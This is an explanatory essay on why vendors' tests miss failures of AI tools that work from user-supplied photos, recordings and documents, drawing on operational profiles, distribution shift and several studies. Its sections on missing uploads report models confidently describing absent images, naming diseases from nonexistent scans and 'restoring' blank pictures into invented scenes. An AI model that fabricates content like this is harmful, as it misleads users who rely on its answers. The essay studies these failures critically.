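# Why testing misses failures when users supply the photos, voices and documents an AI system works from

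## What a conditioning input is and why its source matters

Many AI products build their output from something the user supplies, such as a photo to edit, a voice recording to respond to, or a document to summarize. This material is called the conditioning input because the probability of each possible output depends on it. Before release, the vendor measures how often the product fails on inputs the vendor has chosen. If users later supply inputs that are harder for the system, the test will have underestimated the failure rate, and a product that never failed in testing may fail every day in use.

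Photo restoration shows how much can depend on the input. In March 2026 the software company ON1 announced Restore AI, a tool that repairs, sharpens and colorizes old photographs, and sent the photography site PetaPixel 73 samples of its output. According to PetaPixel's *ON1 Restore AI Turns Old Family Photos into Grotesque Nightmare Fuel* (2026), the tool redrew large faces with makeup and hair that the originals lacked, and badly distorted the faces of people who took up only a small part of the picture. ON1's head of product, Dan Harlacher, told the site that tiny or blurry faces give the tool little data to work from, and that output gets worse as input quality drops. The samples predated the launch, and face restoration was switched on for every picture. ON1 later apologized, saying it had sent some of them by mistake and meant the tool for a broader workflow, according to PetaPixel's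 *‘Restoring’ Old Photos With AI Is a Fundamentally Broken Concept* (2026).

Neither article describes the photos ON1 used to test the tool. But suppose the vendor of a similar tool tested it almost entirely on clear portraits and got good results. Those results would be correct for clear portraits, but customers would then upload faded group shots scanned from family albums, which the tests had barely covered, if at all.

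Old scans are harder because they contain less information. Many different sharp faces could have produced the same blur, so the system has to fill in what is missing from patterns in its training data. *HDRFace* (2026), which presents a face-restoration model, reports that in rare cases, when a photo was severely degraded, the model kept the person's overall identity and expression but made up bangs, eye corners, teeth and earrings.

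### Failure probabilities and failure rates

Let x stand for one conditioning input. Generative systems usually involve some randomness, so the same photo can give a good result on one run and a bad one on the next. The per-input failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one output produced from x is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the same quantity for text queries to a language model and call it the elicitation probability. In their notation B(o) equals 1 if the output o shows the behavior in question and 0 if it does not, so that

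p(x) = the probability that B(o) = 1, when o is a random output for x.

To estimate p(x), a tester runs the same input many times and takes the fraction of outputs that fail. Jones and colleagues found many queries for which this fraction was below 1% but above zero, including some that the model refused on most attempts, so a single good output does not show that an input is safe. If the system has no randomness, p(x) is either 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive.

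The value of p(x) also depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure. A grader who never met the people in an old photograph will accept any plausible face. PetaPixel judged one restored group portrait a failure because relatives would probably not recognize the people in it.

The failure rate is the average of p(x) over a stated distribution of inputs. For a distribution D,

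F(D) = the average of p(x), when x is a random input from D.

A product therefore has one failure rate on the test distribution, the mix of inputs the vendor tests on, and another on the deployment distribution, the mix users bring. Any difference between the two mixes is a distribution shift.

It often helps to divide inputs into strata, groups of similar inputs such as clear portraits or scanned old photos. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), a study of how models cope with data unlike their training data, writes each distribution as a weighted sum of such groups. If w(g) is the share of stratum g in the mix and r(g) is the failure rate within that stratum, then

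F(D) = Σ w(g) · r(g), summed over all strata.

### How an upload can fall outside the test

The simplest kind of mismatch is a change in proportions. Every kind of input that users bring also appears in the test, but some kinds are far more common in deployment than in the test. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for studying distribution shift, calls this subpopulation shift. The benchmark compares training data with test data, but the term also fits differences between test data and deployment. The vendor has some evidence about every stratum, so if it learned the true shares, it could put them into the sum above and correct its estimate.

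A test may also leave out a kind of input that users supply. *WILDS* gives the example of a model trained on medical images from some hospitals and tested on images from another. For a photo tool, the missing kind might be stills from old film. The test then lacks coverage, because w(g) is zero in the test for a stratum that exists in deployment. The results therefore don't limit r(g), which could be anything from 0 to 1.

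Which of these two cases applies depends on how finely the vendor divides its inputs. The "old scans" in a test may come from an archive's good flatbed scanner, while users photograph their prints with a phone under a kitchen lamp. Both carry the same label, but r(g) can differ between them, and correcting the shares will not remove that difference.

Finally, the input may be empty or broken, such as a failed upload, a black frame or a silent recording. Someone who assembles a test set by hand looks at each picture and is unlikely to keep one that did not load. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by asking models questions about pictures without attaching any. The test had 200 questions in 20 categories, according to the news site The Decoder. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture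 more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, and it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. They point out that a forgotten or failed upload would have the same effect, with no warning to the user.

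Other models do much better. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, by pairing a plain black image with each of 1,000 questions. The two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer or pointed out the blank in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered anyway in 72%. Size did not help within the older Qwen2.5-VL generation, where the 7-billion-parameter version registered the blank image but still made up an answer in 25.5% of cases, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so in 40.1%. Neither study covers photo restoration, and a missing file is not the same as a black image. Still, failure on empty input clearly varies from model to model, and a vendor can easily check for it with a black picture.

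### Ordinary inputs and crafted inputs

All of these mismatches arise without anyone wanting the system to fail. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates such unintentional failures from intentional ones, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system. In one of its examples of an attack, noise added to an X-ray image makes a classifier label a normal scan abnormal. Its unintentional failures include distributional shift, common corruptions such as tilted or noisy images, and "incomplete testing", meaning that nobody tested the system in the realistic conditions it was meant for.

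Who supplies an input affects which statistic of p(x) matters most. People with old family photos upload what they have, and the average of p(x) over their uploads describes how often they will be disappointed. An attacker looks for inputs with a high p(x) and can keep looking until one works, so the highest value within reach matters more than the average. Some cases fall in between. The queries that Jones and colleagues used to study misuse were attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, but the researchers sampled them from a fixed distribution and did not adapt them to the model's replies, so averages and other statistics of a distribution still apply to such inputs.

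### The argument

The case against relying on a clean test, meaning one that showed no failures, has three premises.

1. The per-input failure probability p(x) varies greatly between inputs.
2. Test inputs come from a different mix than deployment inputs.
3. Tests are far smaller than deployment.

The conclusion is that a clean test does not bound the failure rate in deployment.

Premises 1 and 2 only do damage together. If r(g) is the same in both mixes, the formula for strata gives

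F(deployment) − F(test) = Σ [deployment share of g − test share of g] · r(g).

The right-hand side is zero if the shares agree, or if every stratum fails equally often, since the differences in share then cancel out. Premise 3 is a separate problem. A small test will often show no failures even when its mix is right, and a large deployment turns a low failure rate into many failures. Jones and colleagues also treat distribution shift and scale as separate reasons why testing misses failures. Their forecasting method deals with scale and assumes that the two distributions are the same.

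Photo restoration provides good evidence for premise 1. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 354 degraded pictures through 20 models and had 56 people score the 7,080 results from 0 to 4. Nearly all scores for animal fur and cartoons were at least 2, the lowest acceptable score in the study, but most scores for small faces, crowds, hands and text were below 2. Scores also varied with the type of damage, and averages were lower for old film, motion blur, low light and surveillance footage. Because each model restored each picture only once, the scores show differences between strata but can't be used to determine p(x) for a single picture.

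On premise 2, Yin and colleagues write that most existing datasets contain only synthetic damage, such as added noise or blur, and do not reflect old photos, old films or images from the internet. Synthetic damage is convenient because the undamaged original is available for comparison. But Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already warned in *Bringing Old Photos Back to Life* that no artificial process realistically reproduces the defects of old photos, and that models trained on imitations do poorly on real ones. Researchers can measure how far test inputs differ from uploads, and the difference may vary by product.

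A vendor that deliberately fills its test with difficult inputs will also get a misleading result, because the test will overestimate the failure rate in deployment. Yin and colleagues chose picture types that they expected to be hard, so their results are not an estimate of how often ordinary customers get a bad restoration. Whether a test overestimates or underestimates failures depends on how its mix of inputs differs from the mix in deployment.

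Premise 3 is the least controversial. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A photo tool will have fewer users, but a popular one can receive many more pictures than its vendor could check by hand.

### Portraits and scans

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restoration tool fails on 1 in 100,000 clear portraits and 1 in 200 old scans. The vendor tests it on 1,000 photos, of which 2% are scans. In deployment, scans are 30% of uploads.

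| | Clear portraits | Old scans | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate within the stratum | 0.001% | 0.5% | depends on the mix |
| Share of the test | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Share of deployment | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 test photos | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Expected failures in 1 million uploads | 7 | 1,500 | 1,507 |

The tool's failure rate on the test mix is 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.005, or about 0.011%. On the deployment mix, the same tool's failure rate is 0.70 × 0.00001 + 0.30 × 0.005, or about 0.15%, which is nearly 14 times higher.

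The vendor will probably find nothing wrong. If the test photos are independent draws from the test mix, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − 0.00011)^1000, or about 90%. A million uploads then produce about 1,500 failures, nearly all on scans. After a test with no failures, statisticians can calculate a confidence bound, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, but it applies only to the mix the vendor tested.

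Changing one assumption at a time separates the effect of the mix from the effect of size. With the deployment mix and still only 1,000 photos, the test would show no failures about 22% of the time, so the vendor would usually get a warning. With 100,000 photos in the original test mix, the vendor would see about 11 failures and know that the tool is imperfect, but would still estimate the rate at about 0.011%, because a larger sample reduces random error without correcting the mix.

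Coverage makes a bigger difference. Scans are 15 times as common in deployment as in the test, and no stratum has grown by more than that, so the deployment rate can be at most 15 times the test rate as long as r(g) stays the same. If the vendor had tested no scans, there would be no such limit. The test rate would be 0.001%, the test would find no failures 99% of the time, and the deployment rate would be about 150 times higher. Blank uploads could matter nearly as much as scans. If one upload in a thousand were blank and the tool returned a made-up picture every time, a million uploads would produce another 1,000 failures, and a test without blank files would reveal none of them.

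## How test inputs differ from what people upload

The vendor's mistake in the example of portraits and scans was to test as if 2% of uploads would be old scans, when the true share was 30%. Software engineers have long tried to measure such shares before testing starts, and they call the full set an operational profile.

### The operational profile

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define an operational profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Testers can estimate how often a program fails under a stated pattern of use, but they cannot show that it will never fail, because all but the most trivial programs have far more possible inputs than anyone can test.

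Engineers and customers first agree on what counts as a failure, on the profile, and on a target failure intensity, which is the number of failures per hour of running time. Testers then select test cases in the proportions the profile gives and keep testing until the results show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the program meets the target. If they select cases strictly at random from an accurate profile, the failure intensity at the end of testing should match what customers experience.

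A reliability figure therefore describes a program together with a pattern of use, just as F(D) describes a product together with a distribution of inputs. The same program can be reliable for one group of customers and unreliable for another. Musa and colleagues introduced the operational profile in 1987 to make testing as realistic as possible (Musa, 1996, *The Operational Profile*). Engineers soon found other uses for it. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended using it to decide how much development effort each function deserves.

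A cash machine's profile can be a short list of operations, such as withdrawals and balance checks. A photo restorer may have only one operation, and whether it fails depends mostly on the picture, so its profile has to include how many pictures are scans, how small the faces are and how bad the damage is.

### Why the mix of uploads is hard to know

Musa and Ackerman expected engineers to learn the profile by talking to customers and, where necessary, studying existing systems. Both are harder when the inputs are private photos, recordings and documents.

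Even researchers who start from real requests often can't use the pictures that came with them. *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for image editing that includes old-photo restoration, collected real editing requests from Reddit and X. To protect privacy, it replaced the users' pictures with public images from the internet, plus a small number from an AI image generator or existing benchmarks. A much cleaner picture may therefore have replaced someone's water-stained wedding photo. A voice test that uses synthetic speech instead of recordings has the same weakness.

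The need for consent further limits which uploads a vendor can study. A vendor may have no right to study business customers' files, and people who refuse to share their data may upload different things from people who agree. Someone with a medical scan or an employment contract has more reason to refuse than someone with a picture of a cat.

A new feature has no usage history, so its vendor has to guess from something similar, perhaps what people ask other people to do. *REALEDIT* (2025) collects photo-editing requests from Reddit. Requests to enhance a picture were 14% more common in it than in two existing test sets, and about 55% of a sample of 500 photos had people as their main subject. The editing models of the time did poorly on the Reddit requests. This is direct evidence that test inputs differ from real ones, though people who ask strangers on Reddit for help are not necessarily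 typical customers of a photo app.

Finally, the profile can change after launch. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) summarizes a large study of how people use ChatGPT. Multimedia, which includes creating and analyzing images, grew from 2% to over 7% of usage after OpenAI released new image-generation features in spring 2025. Over about a year, information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of usage, while technical help fell from 12% to 5%. A profile from before the image release would soon have been badly out of date, in large part because of the vendor's own release.

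### What people want done with their pictures

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southern California, is one of the first large studies of image uploads. It analyzed 42,617 sessions, or complete conversations, in which users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant uploaded at least one image. The sessions came from a random sample from August and September 2024 that excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts.

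A language model wrote two summaries of each session, each at most 50 words long. One described the user's goal, and the other described the image and what the user wanted done with it. The model used 10,000 of the sessions to draw up a list of ten capabilities that the tasks required, such as recognizing objects, reading text in an image, reasoning and writing code. It then labeled each session with one or two of them. Its labels on a sample of 200 sessions matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other.

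About 74% of the sessions needed more than one capability. For instance, a student who uploads a photo of a worksheet and wants the problems solved needs the assistant to recognize what is on the page and reason about it. Testing each capability separately can miss errors that carry over from one step to the next. An assistant that misreads a number in a photographed table, for example, will get the total wrong even if it adds correctly.

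To compare this demand with existing tests, the researchers gathered 253 papers that present benchmarks for models of this kind. They used language models to split the benchmarks into tasks and to label each task with the same ten capabilities. After they removed tasks without still images and a few very broad ones, 866 tasks remained. For each pair of capabilities, they calculated a supply-to-demand ratio:

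S/D = (share of benchmark tasks that need the pair) / (share of real sessions that need the pair).

| Pair of capabilities | Share of Copilot sessions | Benchmark tasks, out of 866 | S/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and text generation | 8.4% | 16 (1.8%) | 0.22 |
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 218 (25.2%) | 3.12 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 85 (9.8%) | 1.26 |
| Code generation and recognition | 3.9% | 3 (0.3%) | 0.09 |
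| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 9 (1.0%) | 0.39 |
| Reading text and text generation | 2.1% | 8 (0.9%) | 0.43 |

Benchmarks concentrate on questions with a definite answer, such as how many objects a picture contains. The most common pair in real use, knowledge with text generation, has a ratio of only 0.22. These users wanted full pieces of writing, such as a research summary or a policy, while the matching benchmark tasks required only a short answer or explanation. The ratio is 0.09 for code generation with recognition, as when a user uploads a sketch of a web page and wants a working version.

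In terms of the formula for strata, S/D is a stratum's test share divided by its deployment share. A ratio of 0.09 means such requests were about 11 times as common among the Copilot sessions as among benchmark tasks, which is not far from the 15-fold difference for scans in the invented example.

The lowest ratios rest on very few tasks, and the labels are uncertain. The two models that labeled the benchmarks disagreed on 500 of 864 image tasks, which a third model settled. Still, if the models overlooked three more tasks that combine code generation with recognition, adding them would raise the ratio only to 0.18. A more serious problem is that the ratio counts a task with ten questions the same as one with ten thousand. Published benchmarks may also differ from the private tests vendors base releases on, which could match real use better.

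Ye and colleagues also examined whether text-only conversations resemble conversations with images. They turned summaries of users' goals into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and called a summary out of distribution if it was unusually far from its nearest neighbors in a reference set. With text-only sessions as the reference set, 76% of image sessions were out of distribution. With image sessions as the reference set, 43% of text-only sessions were. The difference remained when they removed words such as "photo" and "chart" from the summaries. Another detection method flagged at most 30% of image sessions and under 1% of text-only ones, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

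When a vendor adds image uploads to a text assistant, its old logs are a poor guide to how people will use it. But tasks that differ greatly from text-only use aren't necessarily difficult, and many may not even depend on the image. Human annotators judged that in only 30% of 200 image sessions did the user need the image, and that the rest could reasonably have been done with text alone.

The researchers repeated the labeling and the text comparison on 23,413 ChatGPT sessions from November 2024 and January 2025. The ten capabilities fitted these sessions too, and image sessions again differed more from text-only sessions (77%) than text-only sessions did from image sessions (55%). But image editing and generation was the most common main capability in ChatGPT and one of the least common in Copilot, partly because the ChatGPT data did not separate uploaded images from ones the assistant had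 generated. All of the ChatGPT users were in the United States and on desktop computers, so the data leaves out people who take and send pictures on their phones.

Another limitation is that the study compares fairly recent tests with older use. The catalog of benchmarks was last updated in May 2026, but the Copilot sessions date from soon after the assistant gained its visual features, and people may have since learned to use it for other things.

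The researchers also worked from summaries and never saw the images. They confirmed on 200 sessions that the summaries preserved most of the information about capabilities, but acknowledged that fine visual details may be missing. Their results therefore describe what people wanted done, not how blurred, dark or damaged the pictures were. Another benchmark, SnapBench, gives a figure for the share of flawed uploads. The researchers did not measure failures either. A ratio of 0.09 shows that benchmarks rarely cover a type of request, but an assistant might still handle that type well.

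### Public collections of real conversations

Privacy rules prevented Ye and colleagues from releasing the conversations. Outsiders who want real images paired with real questions depend on people who agree to share them. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 230,000 conversations between 73,000 users and 45 vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors talk to one model or compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had already gathered more than 20,000 conversations and about 8,000 votes on a similar site.

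Visitors can vote that both answers are bad, which gives a rough idea of how failure rates differ between types of request. In *VisionArena*, they did so in 11% of votes on requests to describe an image, 29% on coding and 31% on homework. Conversations with a single model contained more coding and homework than the two-model comparisons, and fewer requests for descriptions. Using the votes to estimate the failure rate in single-model conversations would therefore probably give too low a figure, even though both kinds of conversation took place on the same website.

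The collections leave out some of the inputs that matter most for photo tools. Chou and colleagues used an automatic detector to remove images containing human faces from *VisionArena* before releasing it, while more than half of the *REALEDIT* photos were mainly of people. A vendor that tested a photo restorer on *VisionArena* would see almost none of the small faces that Yin and colleagues found such tools handle badly. Both *VisionArena* and *REALEDIT* were also filtered to remove sexual or otherwise unsafe images.

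Some groups of users are also missing. Judging from the languages and questions, Chou and colleagues think most visitors lived in North America, Europe or East Asia and worked in technical fields. They say medicine, geography and visual assistance are underrepresented. In about 15% of the conversations in the largest part of the collection, visitors pressed a button for a random picture instead of supplying their own.

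The two collections also differ from each other. In *WildVision*, visitors were most interested in entertainment, especially games, films and television. *VisionArena* had large groups of requests about code, web design, handwriting and diagrams that Chou and colleagues did not find in the *WildVision* conversations. Two similar websites attracted these different requests within about a year, so neither collection is a reliable guide to what users of a particular product will request.

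Developers of voice and video products can learn even less from these sites. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* that the sites remain largely limited to still images, and that voters often prefer fluent or long answers to accurate ones.

### Tests that are harder than deployment

A vendor that can't reproduce the mix of uploads could test on the most difficult inputs it can find. A tool that handles torn and faded group photos should also handle clear portraits, so the exact mix would no longer matter. Whether this approach works depends on what the vendor wants to learn from the test.

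Difficult inputs are usually better for finding failures. With the invented failure rates used earlier, a test of 1,000 photos that included 2% scans would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A test of 1,000 scans would find about five, with a less than 1% chance of finding none.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this approach debug testing. They contrast it with operational testing, in which the inputs follow the distribution expected in use. Debug testing is effective only if testers guess correctly where the faults are. It may also reveal many failures that rarely occur in use, and repairing those does customers little good. The researchers compared mathematically how reliable a program would be under each approach after programmers had repaired every failure found. Each approach produced the more reliable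 program in some cases.

A test can also rank models correctly without matching real use. To build a test of 500 prompts, Chou and colleagues grouped conversations by topic and drew equally from each group, so rare topics counted as much as common ones. They also left out non-English conversations. The test still ranked 16 models in nearly the same order as the votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be an identical order.

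How well a test agrees with users' votes can depend on whose votes are used. Lu and colleagues made a similar 500-prompt test from their own site, and it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes there. When Chou and colleagues compared the same test with Chatbot Arena votes, the correlation was 0.80. The two comparisons used different sets of models, so the difference in users may not fully explain the gap.

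A comparison on difficult inputs can also miss a decline on easy ones. Suppose the vendor of the restoration tool releases a new version that fails on scans as often as before, but fails on 1 in 1,000 portraits instead of 1 in 100,000. The two versions would score the same on a test made up only of scans, but the failure rate in deployment would rise by nearly half, from about 0.15% to 0.22%.

In the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses a deliberately difficult test based on real conversations and built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Such a test can show whether a new model has corrected the old ones' mistakes, but it is less likely to reveal new mistakes where the old models did well. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

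This warning applies to any estimate of how often failures happen. The test of 1,000 scans would suggest a failure rate of 0.5%, more than three times the true rate in deployment. A cautious vendor might accept an overestimate, but a difficult test does not guarantee one. If 1% of uploads were blank and the tool always invented a picture for them, the deployment rate would be about 1.1%, more than double the harder test's result. To provide an upper limit, the test would have to cover everything that is difficult for the system, including things its designers never thought of.

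Engineers can sometimes use field data to convert the result of a harsh test into a realistic failure rate. Musa and Ackerman describe how Hewlett-Packard tested the built-in software of two new computer terminals. The test engineers used the first terminal much harder than customers would and tried to make it fail. The test produced failures 47,805 times as fast as ordinary use, based on estimated failures during the terminal's first nine months on the market. The engineers divided the second terminal's test result by this factor and predicted a failure rate of 1.41% a year. The observed rate was 1.58%.

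The factor carried over from one terminal to the next, presumably because the two products, their users and the style of testing were similar. An AI vendor can't count on that, because a new model may improve on some strata and get worse on others. In the restoration tool example, the scan test overstated the deployment rate by a factor of 3.3 for the old version and 2.3 for the new one, and the vendor couldn't tell from the test results that the factor had changed.

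A vendor can avoid the conversion by running a separate test on ordinary inputs. OpenAI's system card includes evaluations on prompts representative of ChatGPT use as well as on difficult examples, and the company has also replayed logged conversations with new models. This requires a product that already has users, and a vendor releasing its first photo or voice feature has no uploads to test on.

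## Failures that depend on the photo

Premise 1 is that the chance of failure varies greatly from one input to another. The cleanest way to check this for photos is to change only the photo and see whether the system fails more often. Researchers at Tencent and several universities did this for visual search, in which someone photographs an object and asks what it is.

### Flawed photos in visual search

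In *SnapBench*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) first sampled 5,000 pairs of photos and questions that people had sent to a Tencent search service and ran automated checks on them. In 70.6% of the pairs, the photo or the question had a flaw, and in 58.2% the photo did.

The lower figure is more useful here. The checks flagged any question with fewer than two meaningful words, so a sharp photo with the question "What is this?" counted toward the 70.6%. Photo flaws and question flaws occurred together in 34.7% of pairs, compared with about 27% if they had been independent. The researchers discarded broken images before counting, so these figures leave out failed uploads.

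To measure the effect of flaws, Chen and colleagues collected 1,145 clear photos of plants, food, landmarks and other subjects, in roughly the proportions they had seen in real use. A language model wrote a short question for each photo. Human annotators then decided which of 9,085 captioned pictures were correct matches and which were merely similar.

Next, software damaged each photo in 15 ways, at three levels of severity. The question, the collection and the correct matches stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the damage. This is called a paired design, because each damaged photo is compared with its original.

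The researchers tested 16 retrieval models, which rank the items in a collection by how well they match a query. On clean photos, the first result was correct 63.2% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 39.8% to 79.1%. Mild damage lowered the average by 0.8 points, moderate damage by 3.8 and severe damage by 11.2.

| Type of flaw | Examples | Share of real uploads | Accuracy lost when severe |
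|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | Blur, poor light, compression | 38.4% | 12.5 points |
| Missing content | Cropping, shrinking | 24.6% | 16.3 points |
| Added content | Watermarks, scribbles, screen elements | 17.3% | 10.9 points |
| Changed geometry | Rotation, tilted perspective | 8.7% | 5.2 points |

The shares add up to more than 58.2% because a photo can have several flaws. The flaws in the last three rows are hard to assess because the checks that Chen and colleagues describe measure only blur, darkness, overexposure and compression.

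Seven of the 15 kinds of damage, including poor light and cropping, had little effect on accuracy until the highest level, where it collapsed. A vendor that tested only slightly dark photos would not find out how badly the system does on very dark ones.

Accuracy on clean photos was also a poor predictor of which model would be most accurate on damaged ones. SigLIP-SO400M was correct on 67.0% of clean photos and GME-2B on 61.8%, but when photos were severely cropped or shrunk, SigLIP-SO400M fell to 41.7% and GME-2B only to 53.2%. A vendor that chose between them by testing on clean photos would pick the less accurate model for such photos.

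The user's question also affects accuracy. Searching with the photo and the question together was on average 11.2 points less accurate than searching with the photo alone, a loss as large as severe damage caused. A question such as "What flower is this?" raises the score of every flower in the collection and weakens the evidence from the picture. When the researchers combined damaged photos with damaged questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 points on average, although the separate effects added up to only 6.0. Results varied widely between models, with GME-7B losing 41 points and VLM2Vec-Full gaining almost 10.

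Artificial flaws may not resemble real ones, so Chen and colleagues also tested 200 new uploads, 50 for each type of flaw. First-result accuracy was 9.8 points lower for low-quality photos and 12.4 points lower for photos with missing content. Models that handled artificial flaws well generally handled real ones well too, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This check is weaker than the main experiment because a photo taken in a dark room has no well-lit version to compare it with, and because 50 photos of each type is a small sample.

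How much would a test on clean photos underestimate failures in deployment? Suppose that 58.2% of uploads are flawed and that every flaw is severe. The average model's first result is wrong for 36.8% of clean photos and 48.0% of severely damaged ones, so the failure rate in deployment would be

0.418 × 36.8% + 0.582 × 48.0% = about 43%.

The clean test would be wrong by about 6 points. That matters to users, but it is much smaller than the 14-fold error in the invented example of portraits and scans. The average model already fails on more than a third of clean photos, so its failure rate has less room to multiply. Much of the variation between photos must therefore come from what they show, and visible flaws add to it.

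*SnapBench* can't show how much rare failures depend on the photo, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uploads would almost certainly not appear among its 1,145 queries. It also tests only search. Chat assistants and photo editors could respond to flawed photos quite differently from search, since a chat assistant can ask for a better picture and a photo editor has to invent whatever the picture lacks.

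### Eye photos in Thai clinics

In an older case, Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The system had been about as accurate as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) used observation and interviews to study its introduction at 11 clinics in Thailand, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 photos through the system, and it rejected 21% of them as not good enough to grade.

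The developers had set a high standard for photo quality to avoid wrong diagnoses. But many clinics could not darken the room enough to take good photos, and one nurse said a person could still read some of the blurry photos the system rejected. Patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy.

Whether a rejection counts as a failure depends on who is judging. A developer may see it as the safe response to a bad photo, while a patient who has to take another day off work may disagree. A test that scored only the photos the system accepted would miss the problem.

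Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same photos, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Still, 31.5% of patients received a referral, including those with ungradable photos or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. The early trouble in the clinics showed how much the system's usefulness depended on the room where the nurse took the picture, not that the system was inaccurate.

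### When there is no photo

The Thai system at least rejected pictures it couldn't use. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested in March 2026 often described a picture when there was none. A missing photo is an extreme input with no information in it, so the model must have invented any specific detail in the description.

The invented details were often precise. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were 98 people in the image. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A user who saw only one of these answers would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

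The failure rates in this study depend on how GPT-5 graded the answers. Asadi and colleagues had it check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. They counted all other answers as mirages, their term for descriptions of an image that nobody supplied. A confident answer from general knowledge would count as a mirage even if it described no picture. To reduce this problem, the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions.

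The researchers sent their questions through an application programming interface (API), the channel developers use to connect their own products to a model. In the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, the models acknowledged the missing picture more often, which suggests that those products have extra protection. But when the researchers added a line stating that the message had one attachment, the models invented pictures in the chat interfaces about as often as through the API.

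After the fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots through their APIs in 2026, Google complained that the developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". That objection is fair when API results are used to estimate what people get on the Gemini website. However, many companies build medical, educational and photo products on these APIs, and for them the API result is the relevant one. Their software might even automatically add a line that refers to an attachment when the attachment has failed to arrive.

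OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes a fault that disrupted file uploads for about four hours. Users saw files that never finished loading, so many probably knew something was wrong. They would get no such warning if a file disappeared later, while passing from one piece of software to another.

### Tests that a model can pass without the photo

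If a model can answer a test's questions without the pictures, the test can't show how failures depend on the pictures. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

The researchers trained a small language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading models that could see the X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It relied on clues in the wording and on patterns in how the benchmark's designers wrote the questions. Blurring the X-rays would not change this model's score, and a vendor might mistake that for robustness.

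One remedy is to remove every question that any of the models being compared can answer without images. When the researchers did this with three models, only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions about microscope images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. That drop somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the filter also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, leaving those it was most likely to get wrong.

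Real users ask questions about images that a model can answer from the text alone, as many did in the Copilot sessions described earlier. A realistic test of the whole product should include such questions, but testers can learn little from them about how the product handles a bad photo.

A vendor can also check for this problem while the product is in use. Software can run the same question with and without the picture and compare the answers. If they hardly differ, the model has probably not used the picture. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images that made such comparisons reduced invented descriptions to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. The extra runs take time and cost money, and a question that can be answered from the text alone might set off a false alarm.

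### Restoring photos that were never there

In mid-2026, people began sharing a prompt that made chatbots "restore" pictures that did not exist. Users asked the chatbot to restore an attached photo, apologized for the photo's strange content, and told the chatbot not to ask questions. The author Kris Kashtanova had posted on X that ChatGPT produced bizarre images from this request even when no photo was attached, and other users got frightening results too.

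Gangwar (2026) tried to reproduce this in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*. ChatGPT kept replying that there was no picture when nothing was attached, but it turned a plain white picture into weird and sometimes disgusting scenes. Gemini returned the white picture unchanged. Without an attachment, it invented pictures, including one that the technology site Android Authority decided was too disturbing to publish.

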